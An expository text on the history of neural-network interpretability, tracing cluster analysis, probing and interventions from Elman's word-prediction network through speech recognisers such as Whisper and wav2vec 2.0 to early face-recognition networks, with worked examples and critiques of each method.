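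Even perfect fidelity would not settle this. Suppose two small networks output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on, and each unit turns on when its total is above zero. In the first network, one hidden unit turns on if at least one input is on (a + b − 0.5), and another if both are (a + b − 1.5). The output unit subtracts the second from the first, then subtracts 0.5. In the second network, one hidden unit detects a without b (a − b − 0.5), the other detects b without a (b − a − 0.5), and the output unit adds them and subtracts 0.5. The two networks give the same output for all four possible inputs, so a method that uses only their outputs must produce the same rule for both.

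Switching off the second hidden unit while both inputs are on distinguishes the two networks. Both initially output "no". In the first network, the intervention raises the output total from −0.5 to 0.5, which changes the output to "yes". In the second, it changes nothing because both hidden units are already off.

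## Elman's network for predicting the next word

NETtalk's builders had to supply a phoneme for every letter, and Verschure blamed their phoneme code for the division between vowels and consonants in the hidden layer. A network that predicts the next word needs no such code, because the right answer is the next word in the text. Elman described this approach in technical reports from 1988 onwards, and in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) he trained such a network on simple sentences. The hidden states for nouns and verbs formed separate groups, and the nouns divided further into animate and inanimate ones. Soon afterwards, other researchers obtained similar categories without a network, by counting neighbouring words in a text, which made it unclear whether researchers could learn anything about the network from Elman's categories.

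### A hidden layer that receives its own last state

Words arrive one at a time, so predicting the next one well takes some memory of the earlier ones. Elman provided this with a context layer, which has as many units as the hidden layer. After each word, the network copies the hidden layer's activation vector into the context layer. When the next word arrives, the hidden layer receives this copy together with the new input:

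h(t) = f(Wx(t) + Uh(t−1) + b)

Here x(t) is the input for the current word, h(t−1) is the copied state, and W and U are tables of weights that training adjusts. Every context unit starts at 0.5. Because h(t−1) depends on h(t−2), traces of much earlier words can persist. Networks that feed their states back in this way are called recurrent.

Elman wrote a program that generated the training sentences from a vocabulary of 29 words. The program sorted the words into classes such as humans ("man", "woman"), animals ("cat", "mouse"), aggressors ("dragon", "monster"), breakable things ("glass", "plate") and verbs of destruction ("break", "smash"). It then filled templates such as "human, verb of eating, food" to produce 10,000 sentences of two or three words. The sentences were joined into one stream of about 27,500 words, with nothing to mark where each ended.

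The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units. Each word had its own input unit and output unit, which left two units spare in each of those layers. In this code "cat" was no closer to "mouse" than to "smash", so any similarity between words had to come from their order. The network went through the stream six times.

It could not have predicted every word correctly, since several words can follow "man". The best it could do was learn how often each one does. Suppose a certain word comes next in a fraction p of cases. If its output unit always gives the value y, the average squared error is

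p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y²

which is smallest when y = p. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards the frequencies of the next word in the corpus. Elman compared the two and found an average cosine of 0.916 between the network's outputs and the true frequencies, where 1 would mean that the proportions match perfectly. The usual error measure, 0.88, is much less informative, because a network that simply turns all its outputs off already gets 1.0.

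### Nouns, verbs and a word called "zog"

Elman then ran the stream through the trained network once more, averaged the hidden states for each of the 29 words, and clustered the averages as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done. The resulting tree first separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided by whether they need a direct object, can take one or never take one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimate nouns, breakable things and food formed separate groups.

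These are largely the classes from which Elman's program had built the sentences, so Verschure's charge of circularity still partly applies. But here the designer's categories entered through the order of the words, not through how each word was encoded, and the network had to recover them from that order.

Averaging each word's hidden states may have helped group the words by category. Tony Plate warned Elman that a hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and that words of one category tend to follow the same words. Their average states could therefore be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. In response, Elman clustered all the individual states, one for each occurrence of a word. The states for each word, including "boy", all fell into that word's branch, and the upper branches were the same as before.

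The first of these results would probably have appeared without training. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, gave a recurrent network random weights and fed it letter strings from a small artificial grammar. The hidden states clustered by the last two letters. In this grammar the last two letters determine which letters may come next, so the clusters also matched the states of the grammar.

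A network with one hidden unit and two possible inputs shows why this happens. Suppose input A halves the unit's value, and input B halves it and adds 0.5. If the value starts between 0 and 1, it ends up in the lower half of that range after A and in the upper half after B. After two A's it lies between 0 and 0.25, and after B then A it lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The last input determines the half and the one before it determines the quarter within that half, so clusters form without any learning. Kolen calls the clustering that researchers had credited to training "a property independent of its training". The same problem arises when researchers apply sparse autoencoders, a much later tool for finding readable items in hidden layers, to untrained networks.

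Kolen's result explains why all the occurrences of "boy" are grouped together, but not why "cat" is near "mouse". In an untrained network those two words have unrelated random weights, so their individual states would be close mainly by chance. The upper branches of the tree of individual states are therefore Elman's best evidence of learning. A tree from an untrained copy of the network would have made the case much stronger, but Elman does not report one.

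Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", in a fresh set of sentences. With the weights frozen, the average state for "zog" took the same place in the tree that "man" had occupied. Elman compares this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its position in a sentence. But Plate's warning applies here too, because "zog" occurred in exactly the positions where "man" would have, so the two averages covered the same kinds of context. If "zog" used one of the spare input units, the weights from that unit were still random, because training does not change the weights from a unit that is always off. In that case, anything "zog" had in common with "man" must have come from the context layer.

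### Why Clark compared the tree to a theory of competence

The philosopher Andy Clark thought trees of this kind filled a gap in connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks. In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), he describes a competence theory as one that gives the abstract structure of a solution to a problem but leaves open how a particular system carries it out. A grammar of English, for instance, does not specify the order in which a speaker applies its rules. Classical cognitive scientists expected a system's processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of such a theory. Connectionists had no such theory to start from, because they trained a network first and then had to find out what it had learned.

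Clark considered a fully interpreted cluster analysis "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory". The comparison is reasonable up to a point, because the tree it produces describes a network by its categories and leaves out the individual weights. Networks with very different weights can therefore share the same tree. But unlike a grammar, a tree has no rules for combining its categories.

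### The same categories from counting neighbours

Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, looked for word classes directly in 40 million words from internet discussion groups. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared in each of four positions, one or two places before or after it. This gave each word 600 numbers (4 × 150). They then clustered the words by the rank correlation between their numbers.

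A small invented example with four words and four kinds of neighbour shows how this works.

| Word | "the" just before | "to" just before | "the" just after | "is" just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 40 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| dog | 25 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| chase | 2 | 20 | 30 | 1 |
| see | 3 | 50 | 45 | 1 |

The first step is to replace each row by its ranks, with 1 for the highest count. "Cat" becomes (1, 4, 3, 2), "dog" (1, 3, 4, 2), "chase" (3, 2, 1, 4) and "see" (3, 1, 2, 4). The rank correlation of two words is

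ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between their ranks in one column and n is the number of columns. For "cat" and "dog" the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. "Chase" and "see" also have a correlation of 0.8. Every pair of one noun and one verb comes out at −0.6 or −0.8, so the two nouns join first, as do the two verbs, and the groups join last. A word that is ten times as common has higher counts but the same ranks, which is why Finch and Chater chose this measure.

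The real tree had branches for several kinds of words, including nouns, verbs, adjectives, prepositions, pronouns and numbers. Some smaller branches grouped words by meaning. One held countries, another held computer terms, and "finally" lay next to "eventually". Finch and Chater set aside a few items without a clear word class, such as single letters, and judged fewer than 5 per cent of the rest to be in the wrong branch. They had named the branches themselves, after the most common kind of word in each. Redington, Chater and Finch later found that similar counts were highly informative about word class in recordings of adult speech from a database for child language research.

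Finch and Chater also described each letter by its neighbouring letters and used a small clustering network to divide the letters into two groups, which were exactly the vowels and the consonants. This network had no phonemes to learn from, so the main division in NETtalk's tree could be found from spelling alone.

None of this text was Elman's, however. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, made the more direct comparison by repeating Elman's simulation and analysing both the network and its training sentences. Their network learned less well, with an error of 0.2 against the true frequencies, compared with 0.05 for Elman's. When they averaged the hidden states by current word, as Elman had, nouns and verbs separated poorly. Averaging by the word the network had to predict gave much better clusters.

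Chater and Conkey then calculated from the sentences, without using the network, how likely every other word was to come after each word, and clustered these probabilities. The resulting tree was very similar to the one from the hidden states averaged by current word. They concluded that the network was successfully sampling this statistic, and that the structure of the data, not the type of network, limited how good the clusters could be. This is the kind of baseline that was missing for NETtalk, although they judged the similarity of the trees by eye.

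### Thornton's argument

Thornton (1994) argued from this work, in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, that if simple counting produces the same categories as cluster analysis, then the cluster analyses mainly reveal the statistics of the training environment and hardly anything about the networks. Researchers had hoped that cluster analysis would connect a network's weights and activations to the categories people use in thinking. Thornton did not consider the result entirely bad news, since concepts in general might rest on statistical regularities of this kind.

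The argument is right that anyone who finds nouns and verbs in a hidden layer has to show that the same analysis of the text would not have found them too. But we may still learn something about the network from the tree. The sentences have the same statistics whether or not anyone trains a network on them, but a network with random weights would not match the frequencies of the next word as closely as Elman's did. Thornton accepts that networks like Elman's sample the statistic, and treats this as a theory of what they compute that leaves out how they compute it.

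Elman's network predicts only from its hidden layer, so two hidden states that require different predictions must differ. After successful training, the hidden layer must therefore carry the relevant statistics. It doesn't have to arrange them as the tree suggests, because distant hidden states can produce the same output, as in Bullinaria's network. In *Graded State Machines* (1991), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained networks of Elman's type on an artificial grammar. When a network had as few hidden units as the task allowed, its hidden states came to correspond to the states of the grammar. But a network could also recognise the grammar's strings perfectly without this correspondence.

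The dispute has returned with language models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, re-examined claims that these models contain representations of place, time, pain and emotion, using static word vectors as the baseline. Like Finch and Chater's counts, these vectors record which words tend to occur together and do not vary with the sentence in which a word appears.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark made one of the claims after training probes to predict the coordinates of places and the years historical figures died. The table shows how much of the variation each source of information could explain, where 1 is perfect prediction. The last two rows cover only places and people that have a vector based on their own Wikipedia article.

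| Source of the prediction | Coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged vectors of the words in the name | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Llama-2 models, as first published | 0.88–0.91 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B, same places and people | 0.89–0.90 | 0.82 |

So a large part of what looked like a map and a timeline could be recovered from word associations, especially when the vector represented the right person or place. The language model did better on places, but mostly because it put them in the right country. Within countries, its predicted latitudes correlated only 0.35 with the true ones. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, predictions for that continent failed for every source, including the language models.

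Barenholtz draws a narrower conclusion than Thornton did. The results show that accurate probes are not enough to establish that language models have an internal map, but they do not show that the models lack one. Whether the network uses what the interpreter has named is a separate question, and answering it requires intervening on the network.

### An experiment on large and small animals

Elman's sentences would suit such an intervention well. Large animals such as dragons eat people, other animals or food in these sentences, while small animals eat only food. The right prediction after "eat" therefore depends on the subject, and by then information about the subject is available only in the network's context layer. An experimenter could take the average hidden state for "dragon" and "monster" and subtract the average for "mouse" and "dog". The experimenter could then present "cat", add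 this difference to the state copied into the context layer, and present "eat".

If the network uses something large animals have in common, it should now predict people and animals in addition to food, even though "cat" was not used to calculate the difference. If it handles each subject separately, the change should have no more effect than a random change of the same size. No such intervention appears in Elman's paper or in the critics' replies.

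The experimenter would have to look at the prediction after "eat", not the one directly after "cat". Because the output totals are weighted sums, adding the difference between two group averages to a hidden state changes each total by exactly the average difference in that total between the groups. The prediction directly after "cat" would therefore shift in the expected direction even if the network had learned about each animal separately.

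Nothing in the training sentences connects the word "dragon" with size, so even a clear success would not mean that the description "large animal" came from the network. Elman acknowledges that the content of the categories "is not known to the network", and repeats Jay McClelland's comparison of the task to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

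## Networks that recognise speech

Elman's network received one word at a time, but recorded speech has no such divisions. Neighbouring sounds affect each other, so the "d" in "dee" and the "d" in "doo" look quite different in a recording, although listeners hear the same consonant. Two years before the paper on word prediction, Elman and David Zipser trained small networks on recorded speech and described hidden units that responded to vowels or to consonants. Researchers have looked for such categories in speech networks ever since, most recently in Whisper, OpenAI's widely used transcription model.

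### From sound to letters

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. Some networks take these numbers directly, while others take a spectrogram, which a computer makes by cutting the recording into short overlapping slices and measuring how strong each range of frequencies is in each slice. Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, studied DeepSpeech2, a recogniser that receives 161 frequency measurements every 10 milliseconds. People assigned one of its 29 output units to each letter of the alphabet, and one each to the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no symbol.

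A network that gives one symbol per slice produces far more symbols than the text has letters. A fixed rule merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks, written "-", so that "cc-a-tt" becomes "cat". Training raises the combined probability of all the sequences that the rule turns into the right text. Suppose the text is "a" and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first of two slices and 0.5 in the second, with the rest going to the blank. The sequences "aa", "a-" and "-a" all reduce to "a", so the text gets a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The target specifies only the spelling, not which sounds were spoken or where one ends and the next begins.

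A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that can distinguish two words of a language, as b and d distinguish "bad" from "dad". Phonemes depend on the language as well as on the sound. *The Representation of Speech in Deep Neural Networks* (Scharenborg, van der Gouw and colleagues, 2019) gives an example: the vowels in "bed" and "bad" are different phonemes in English, but Dutch listeners assign both to the same phoneme. Most of the studies below use recordings in which a person or a program has marked the "phones", the individual speech sounds as they occur. A network that learns only from spelling never receives these marks. Belinkov and Glass expected such a network to develop something like phonemes on its own, because English spelling is a poor guide to sound (the "g" in "bought" is silent).

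### Nine syllables and a "vowel unit"

For *Learning the hidden structure of speech* (1988), Elman and Zipser recorded one man saying "ba", "bi", "bu", "da", "di", "du", "ga", "gi" and "gu", about 56 times each. They turned each recording into a spectrogram of 16 frequency ranges and 20 time steps, covering 64 milliseconds. These 320 numbers were the input to a network with two to six hidden units, which fed one output unit for each label. They trained the network on half of the 505 recordings and tested it on the other half.

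The networks learned the training half of the data perfectly. On the test half, the error rate was 16 per cent for the network that labelled whole syllables, 1.5 per cent for one that labelled only the vowel, and 7.9 per cent for one that labelled only the consonant. When Elman and Zipser randomly distorted the inputs during training, these rates fell to 10, 0.3 and 5 per cent, so a recogniser that combined the vowel and consonant networks would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

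To see what the hidden units did, the researchers averaged each unit's activity for each kind of sound and drew the averages as a column of shaded boxes. They named the units from these drawings. In one experiment they cut a consonant piece and a vowel piece out of every syllable, which gave 18 kinds of piece, and assigned each kind a random code on the output units. One of the six hidden units was on for all nine kinds of consonant piece and off for all nine kinds of vowel piece. Another was on only for "d", whichever vowel followed, although the three kinds of "d" had unrelated codes. The meaning of a third unit depended on the consonant unit. It signalled "g" if the consonant unit was also on, and the vowel of "bi" otherwise.

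Verschure's objection to NETtalk, that the designers had put the division between vowels and consonants into the output code, doesn't apply here because the codes were random and would contain such a division only by chance. But the division may have come from the recordings, and Elman and Zipser note that the distinction was "implicit in the stimuli". Each consonant piece began 5 milliseconds before the speaker's mouth opened, while the vowel pieces came from well inside the vowel. A unit that only detected the abrupt start of the consonant pieces would look just like a consonant unit.

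Elman and Zipser then trained a network without any labels to reproduce its own input through a few hidden units. They called one unit "a vowel unit" because it was strongly on for "ba", "da" and "ga" and off for the other six syllables. Seeing this pattern requires knowing which syllables share a vowel, and the network never received that information. The name is also broader than the drawing supports, because the unit responded to one vowel, spoken by one man, and they add that it encoded some information about consonants too.

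A unit that responds only to the vowel is less surprising than a count of possible patterns suggests. If a unit is simply on or off for each of nine syllables, there are 2⁹ − 2 = 510 possible patterns, leaving out "always on" and "always off". Only six of them (2³ − 2) depend on the vowel alone, and another six on the consonant alone, so both kinds of unit would be rare if the patterns were random. But "ba", "da" and "ga" share much of their sound, so even a unit with random weights would tend to treat them alike. The right comparison is an untrained network, but Elman and Zipser do not report one. They also do not report switching the vowel unit off to see how the reproduced sound changed.

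Two other units in the same network fitted neither vowels nor consonants and responded to "some feature that is not easily described". Such units were quite common. A larger experiment used 15 minutes of continuous speech and eight hidden units. The activity of the units held steady for about the length of a syllable, but Elman and Zipser found it difficult to say what the units stood for. Still, they could train a second network, which today would count as a probe, to recognise the nine syllables from this activity. Its error rate was 13.5 per cent, or 5.8 per cent without "ga", which caused most of the errors.

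### Whether phonemes need phoneme labels

By 2015, speech recognisers had several hidden layers, and developers commonly trained them on recordings in which every short slice was labelled with its speech sound, or phone. *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories* (Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani, 2015) describes single units in such a network that responded most strongly to sounds made in a particular way or at a particular place in the mouth. This selectivity appeared in the first hidden layer and became clearer in deeper ones. But the network had been trained to tell phonemes apart, so the study could not show whether phoneme categories would form without that objective.

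Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016), in *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with and without labels on the same recordings. The network with labels had to produce a random list of 40 numbers for each phone, so the researchers supplied the categories but did not encode which features the phones shared. The networks without labels modelled or reproduced their input, 11 slices of a spectrogram. The researchers then classified each activation vector by the labels of the vectors closest to it. In the network with labels, phone classification was up to 11 per cent better from deeper layers than from the input, and those layers revealed less about whether the speaker was a man or a woman. In the networks without labels, phone classification improved by no more than 2.7 per cent.

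Even with labels, single units did not come to represent individual phonemes. As whole layers became better at distinguishing phones, fewer of their individual units were highly informative. Räsänen and colleagues warn that a unit's natural preference for some coherent group of sounds doesn't make the unit a representation of a category.

A later network, wav2vec 2.0, can be trained without human labels. It takes the raw waveform and learns to pick out the true content of a hidden stretch of speech from several false alternatives. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared its layers with spectrograms, phone labels and word vectors. In the version with 12 main layers, the first layers resembled a spectrogram. Information about phones was clearest around layers 6 and 7, and information about word meaning around layers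 7 and 8, after which the layers became more like the input again. When developers trained the network further to transcribe speech, the last few layers no longer reverted towards the input and became better at identifying words.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the same model before it was trained to transcribe speech. The table shows how accurately a probe identified the phone and the speaker from a single slice, averaged so that rare phones and speakers count as much as common ones.

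| Layer | Phone (per cent) | Speaker (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the main layers) | 39.9 | 43.7 |
| 3 | 55.6 | 70.4 |
| 6 | 69.8 | 45.7 |
| 9 | 70.3 | 63.6 |
| 12 | 46.3 | 94.5 |

Phones were much easier to decode from wav2vec 2.0, which had never received phone labels, than from Räsänen's 2016 networks. The most likely reason is the task. Räsänen's networks received about an eighth of a second of sound and were trained only to compress it or model its statistics. Wav2vec 2.0 can use the whole utterance and is trained to predict what belongs in a gap, and information about which speech sounds are likely there would help. But it is also a much larger network with far more training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

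DeepSpeech2 was trained to output letters. Belinkov and Glass trained a probe to choose among 60 phone symbols for each slice of audio. Always choosing the most common one, "s", would have been right 7.25 per cent of the time. The probe was right 33.67 per cent of the time on the fifth recurrent layer, the best of the seven, but it did better still on the network's first layer and on the spectrogram itself. The phones were already decodable from the data, and most of them were harder to decode from deeper layers, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the network discovered phonemes while learning to spell.

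Part of this loss arises because each of the first two layers skips every other slice, which leaves the probe with fewer examples and a coarser view of time. When Belinkov and Glass removed the skipping, the losses were smaller but followed the same general pattern. The fifth recurrent layer was better than the input for sounds such as "ch", though, perhaps because recognising them takes more context. A smaller version of the recogniser got more words wrong, 15 per cent against 12, yet the probe reached 37.77 per cent on that version's best recurrent layer. Evidently, a network can become better at transcription while phones become harder to identify from its deeper layers.

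### Categories with labels and categories without

Scharenborg and colleagues point out that analysts of speech have an advantage over analysts of images, because linguists have spent decades compiling an inventory of speech sounds. The researchers trained a network only to tell vowels from consonants in Dutch, and it classified 85.5 per cent of slices of speech correctly. They plotted 1,024 slices as dots, placing those with similar activation vectors close together, and coloured the dots by phoneme. Dots of the same colour lay together, and plosives such as "p" were clearly separate from fricatives such as "s". The researchers conclude that the network had learned categories that people use, although it had not been taught them.

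The colours came from the linguists' inventory of phonemes. Someone who coloured the same dots by loudness or by microphone might have found other groups, but nobody had labels for those. Slices of audio from the same phoneme also resemble one another before they enter any network. When Belinkov and Glass grouped the slices of their recordings, the input spectrogram gave fairly clean groups of phones, and most later layers gave less clear ones.

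Work on current models depends on labels in the same way. Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into activation vectors, and a decoder, which turns those into text. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the encoder of a small Whisper model and on HuBERT, a model that learns from unlabelled speech. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, which here had 6,144 entries. The researchers named a feature after a phoneme if an alignment program had marked that phoneme in more than half of the slices of audio where the feature was active.

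With these names, the features identified the phoneme in 92 per cent of new slices for Whisper and 89 per cent for HuBERT. The scoring was generous, because a slice counted as correct if any one of its roughly 50 active features had the right name.

Aparin and colleagues also used other models to name the features. One model described the sounds that activated a feature, and a language model summarised the descriptions. This produced names missing from the researchers' labels, such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". But a feature that responded to the sound "ba" was named "a man is speaking". The describing model had learned mainly from music and everyday sounds and had no vocabulary for phonetics, so it described a voice where another interpreter would have identified a phoneme.

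Researchers can sometimes change a network's behaviour by adjusting its features without saying what each feature stands for. Whisper sometimes writes words when nobody is speaking. Aparin and colleagues selected the 100 features that best predicted this error and shifted each one in the direction that predicted less of it. Whisper then detected speech in 11 per cent of recordings without speech, down from 37 per cent, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. With a shift three times as strong, the word error rate rose to 98.4 per cent. The moderate shift shows that these features affect what Whisper does.

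In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) tested a large Whisper model on 700 artificial recordings they had made with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit better. Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity for white noise. Replacing an encoder component restored the spoken word in 130 cases, and replacing a decoder component did so in 126. They conclude that the encoder, which many had assumed to handle only sound, also contributes expectations about meaning. The test seems lenient, though, because a case apparently counted if any one of many components restored the word.

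They also found that Whisper can get stuck repeating itself, and that changing a single component, one of 640 of its type in the decoder, stopped this in 78.1 per cent of the cases they tested.

The same study found information that Whisper seems not to use. A probe could tell real speech from other sounds with 100 per cent accuracy from the decoder's state at the end of a transcript, in layers 10 to 28, even though Whisper had written coherent words for both. The probe may have picked up traces of the invented text rather than of the sound.

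Interventions of this kind are still fairly new in speech research. *Behind the Scenes* (2025), which examines how Whisper adapts to recognising emotions, notes that most work on speech models still consists of probing. Newer studies also use probing. *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (2026) applies it to every encoder layer of a small Whisper model to see how the model handles speech affected by dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speaking.

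### Speakers inside a transcription network

In an early test, reported in *What does a network layer hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) trained a second network to turn a speech recogniser's hidden states back into sound. The deeper the layer, the less the speakers differed in the resulting speech, and the less noise remained. This seemed to confirm that a transcription network discards the voice, as one might expect, since the text of a sentence is the same whoever says it.

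Probes give different results. Glazer and colleagues trained one on 2,000 labelled recordings to tell male from female speakers, and it was right 94.6 per cent of the time at layer 25 of Whisper's 32-layer encoder. Another probe distinguished four English accents with 97.0 per cent accuracy at layer 22. Shen and colleagues used a probe to identify individual speakers. After wav2vec 2.0 was trained to transcribe speech, speakers became harder to identify towards its last layers, but the probe still beat the baseline at every layer.

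In wav2vec 2.0, some of this information may be left over from the earlier training on hidden stretches of sound. The recordings are audiobooks, and if each reader used their own microphone and room, a probe trained to identify speakers could partly be detecting those instead of the voice. Still, the information isn't obvious in a single slice of sound, since a simple classifier using 25 standard acoustic measurements picked the right speaker only 6.1 per cent of the time.

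A probe's accuracy doesn't show how large a part the speaker plays in a layer. A layer of 768 units can vary slightly with the speaker along a few directions, and a probe will find those directions even if nearly all the other variation concerns something else. Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure. They predicted the activation vectors from a description of the recording, which included its acoustics, its phones, its words and its speaker, and measured the share of the variation that the prediction missed:

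unexplained share = (squared error of the prediction) / (total squared variation)

They then left out one part of the description at a time. Suppose the share is 0.50 with the full description, 0.51 without the speaker and 0.56 without the phones. In that case, the phones contribute more to the layer than the speaker does, even if the speaker is easier to decode.

Leaving the speaker out of the description weakened its predictions less than leaving out the phones or the acoustics did, and the effect was even smaller after the network was trained to transcribe speech. But in a version trained to identify speakers, the top layers became almost unpredictable without the speaker. This may reconcile the probe results with what Li and colleagues heard, since a voice can fade from the reconstructed sound and still leave a trace that a probe can find. However, parts of the description that contain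 more numbers tend to explain more, so it is safer to compare the same part across models than to rank the parts within one model.

None of this shows whether a transcription network uses the speaker information it carries. It could, because the same vowel has different frequencies in different voices, so allowing for the voice would help to identify the vowel. The reversed probe cannot settle this, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, because it reads the network's internal states without changing them.

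At least one system does seem to use the information in Whisper's encoder. Qwen2-Audio, a model that answers questions about recordings, combines an unchanged copy of that encoder with a language model. When Glazer and colleagues asked it whether a speaker was a man or a woman, it was right 87.8 per cent of the time. They take the probe's higher score as a sign that the model contains information that its answers don't reflect, but the probe had also been trained for this task on 2,000 labelled examples. The answers are better evidence that the information is used, because Qwen2-Audio's language model receives the recording only through the encoder. It is still not known whether Whisper's own decoder uses the same information.

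## Networks that recognise faces

Just as transcription networks carry information about the speaker, face recognition networks carry information about lighting, camera angle and gender, even when their training labels give only people's identities. Face networks also help explain why it is so often hard to say what a single hidden unit represents, and the explanation starts with a small network from 1990.

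Early face recognition programs measured distances between parts of the face. In *EMPATH*, Cottrell and Metcalfe (1990) instead let a network find its own features, which they called holons. The name is short for "emotion pattern recognition using holons". The earlier pattern recogniser WISARD also worked without facial measurements.

### EMPATH's 160 photographs

Cottrell and Metcalfe photographed twenty psychology students, ten men and ten women, who each tried to look astonished, delighted, pleased, relaxed, sleepy, bored, miserable and angry. They lined up the 160 pictures by the eyes and mouth, reduced them to 64 × 64 pixels, and equalised their brightness and contrast so that the network could not use either to classify the faces.

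The system has two stages. First, a compression network passes the 4,096 numbers of a picture through 40 hidden units and learns to reproduce the picture at its output. Like Elman and Zipser's speech network, it learns without labels. Recognition networks then take the 40 hidden values as input and learn from labels. The identity and gender network has no hidden layer of its own, while the emotion network has 20 hidden units and eight outputs.

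The system identified the student correctly in 99 per cent of the training pictures and the gender in all of them. The perfect score for gender adds little to the score for identity. The only identity error was mistaking one woman for another in a single picture, so anyone with a list of the ten women could have worked out every gender correctly from the identity answers. The same is true of almost any other division of the twenty students, such as those born on odd and even dates. To show that the hidden layer separates men from women in general, researchers need to test it on new people.

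Emotions were harder. The students acted astonishment and delight enthusiastically but did not express misery, boredom or sleepiness very clearly, so the labels record what the researchers asked for rather than what the pictures show. The emotion network was at first much better at recognising positive expressions, and further training improved its results on some categories but worsened them on others. On 40 pictures of five new people, it again did best on positive emotions, and its results got worse with further training.

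Cottrell and Metcalfe also asked ten people whether each of 40 pictures was a good example of each adjective. People mostly confused neighbouring emotions. In 45 of 50 cases, they accepted a "pleased" face as a good example of "delighted". Their answers put astonished, delighted and pleased in one group, and sleepy, bored, miserable and angry in another. Ten trained networks roughly followed this pattern but also made more distant confusions, such as "angry" for a delighted face. These confusions may come from the procedure, because the researchers had set the threshold so that the networks answered "yes" about as often as people did.

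### Holons

When Cottrell and Metcalfe drew the weights of the 40 hidden units as pictures, the results looked like white noise. They then applied principal components analysis to the hidden values. This method finds the weighted combination of values that varies most across the input pictures, then the one that varies most among combinations at right angles to the first, and so on. The compression network's output layer could turn each combination back into a picture, and these pictures looked like blurred, ghostly faces.

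Cottrell and Metcalfe called such features holons. A holon depends on the whole object, here the whole face, rather than on a part such as the nose. Ideally, the information should also be spread as evenly as possible over the units. They proposed holons as an alternative to the "grandmother cell", an imagined neuron that responds to one particular person. They admitted that it is hard to define a whole object precisely.

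The ghostly faces closely resembled the "eigenfaces" that Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland had obtained by applying principal components analysis directly to photographs, so the data alone would have given much the same reading without a network. Cottrell's later models use principal components analysis in place of the compression network. Cottrell's *What can computational models tell us about face processing?* describes one that filters a picture, reduces the 40,600 filter outputs to 50 principal components and passes these to a classifier for six expressions. It classified new faces correctly 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.6 per cent agreement among people, but for fear it was right only 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for people. Dailey, Cottrell and colleagues (2002), in a paper also called *EMPATH*, report a correlation of 0.942 between the model's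 and people's answers to blends of two expressions.

The hidden layer as a whole had a clear structure, although its individual units looked like noise, as one would expect in a network of this kind.

### A rotation that changes every unit but not the output

Suppose that the hidden units are linear, meaning that they pass on their totals unchanged, and leave out the biases. The compression network then computes

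h = Ax  and  x̂ = Bh

where x is the picture, h the activation vector, x̂ the reproduced picture, and A and B are tables of weights. Now rotate the hidden vector by replacing A with RA, where R is a rotation, and replace B with BRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the rotation in the opposite direction. The new output is

BRᵀRAx = BAx

because the two rotations cancel. Every hidden unit may now have a different value, but the output is the same for every possible picture.

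Two hidden units are enough to show what this does to labels. In an invented example, unit 1 is on when a face has glasses and unit 2 when it has a beard. The brightness of one dot in the output is 2h₁ + h₂. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the units the new values

h₁* = (h₁ − h₂)/√2  and  h₂* = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

and changes the output weights from 2 and 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 3/√2 ≈ 2.12.

| Face | Units before | Units after | Brightness, before and after |
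|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |
| Beard only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 3 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Before the rotation, the labels "glasses" and "beard" fit the units perfectly. Afterwards, unit 1 has the same value for a face with both features as for a face with neither, and no simple label fits it. Swapping two hidden units only moves their labels, whereas a rotation can leave no unit that either label fits. The error is the same before and after the rotation, so training does not favour the version that people can read. A recognition network that takes the hidden values as input can adjust its weights for the rotation, just as the output layer can.

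After the rotation, the hidden code still represents the glasses and the beard, but as directions, which are weighted combinations of units. This is why principal components analysis could find faces where the single units showed noise. If the hidden code rotates, its principal components rotate with it, and the output layer turns them into the same pictures. However, the method picks out directions by how much the code varies along them, a criterion the interpreter chose.

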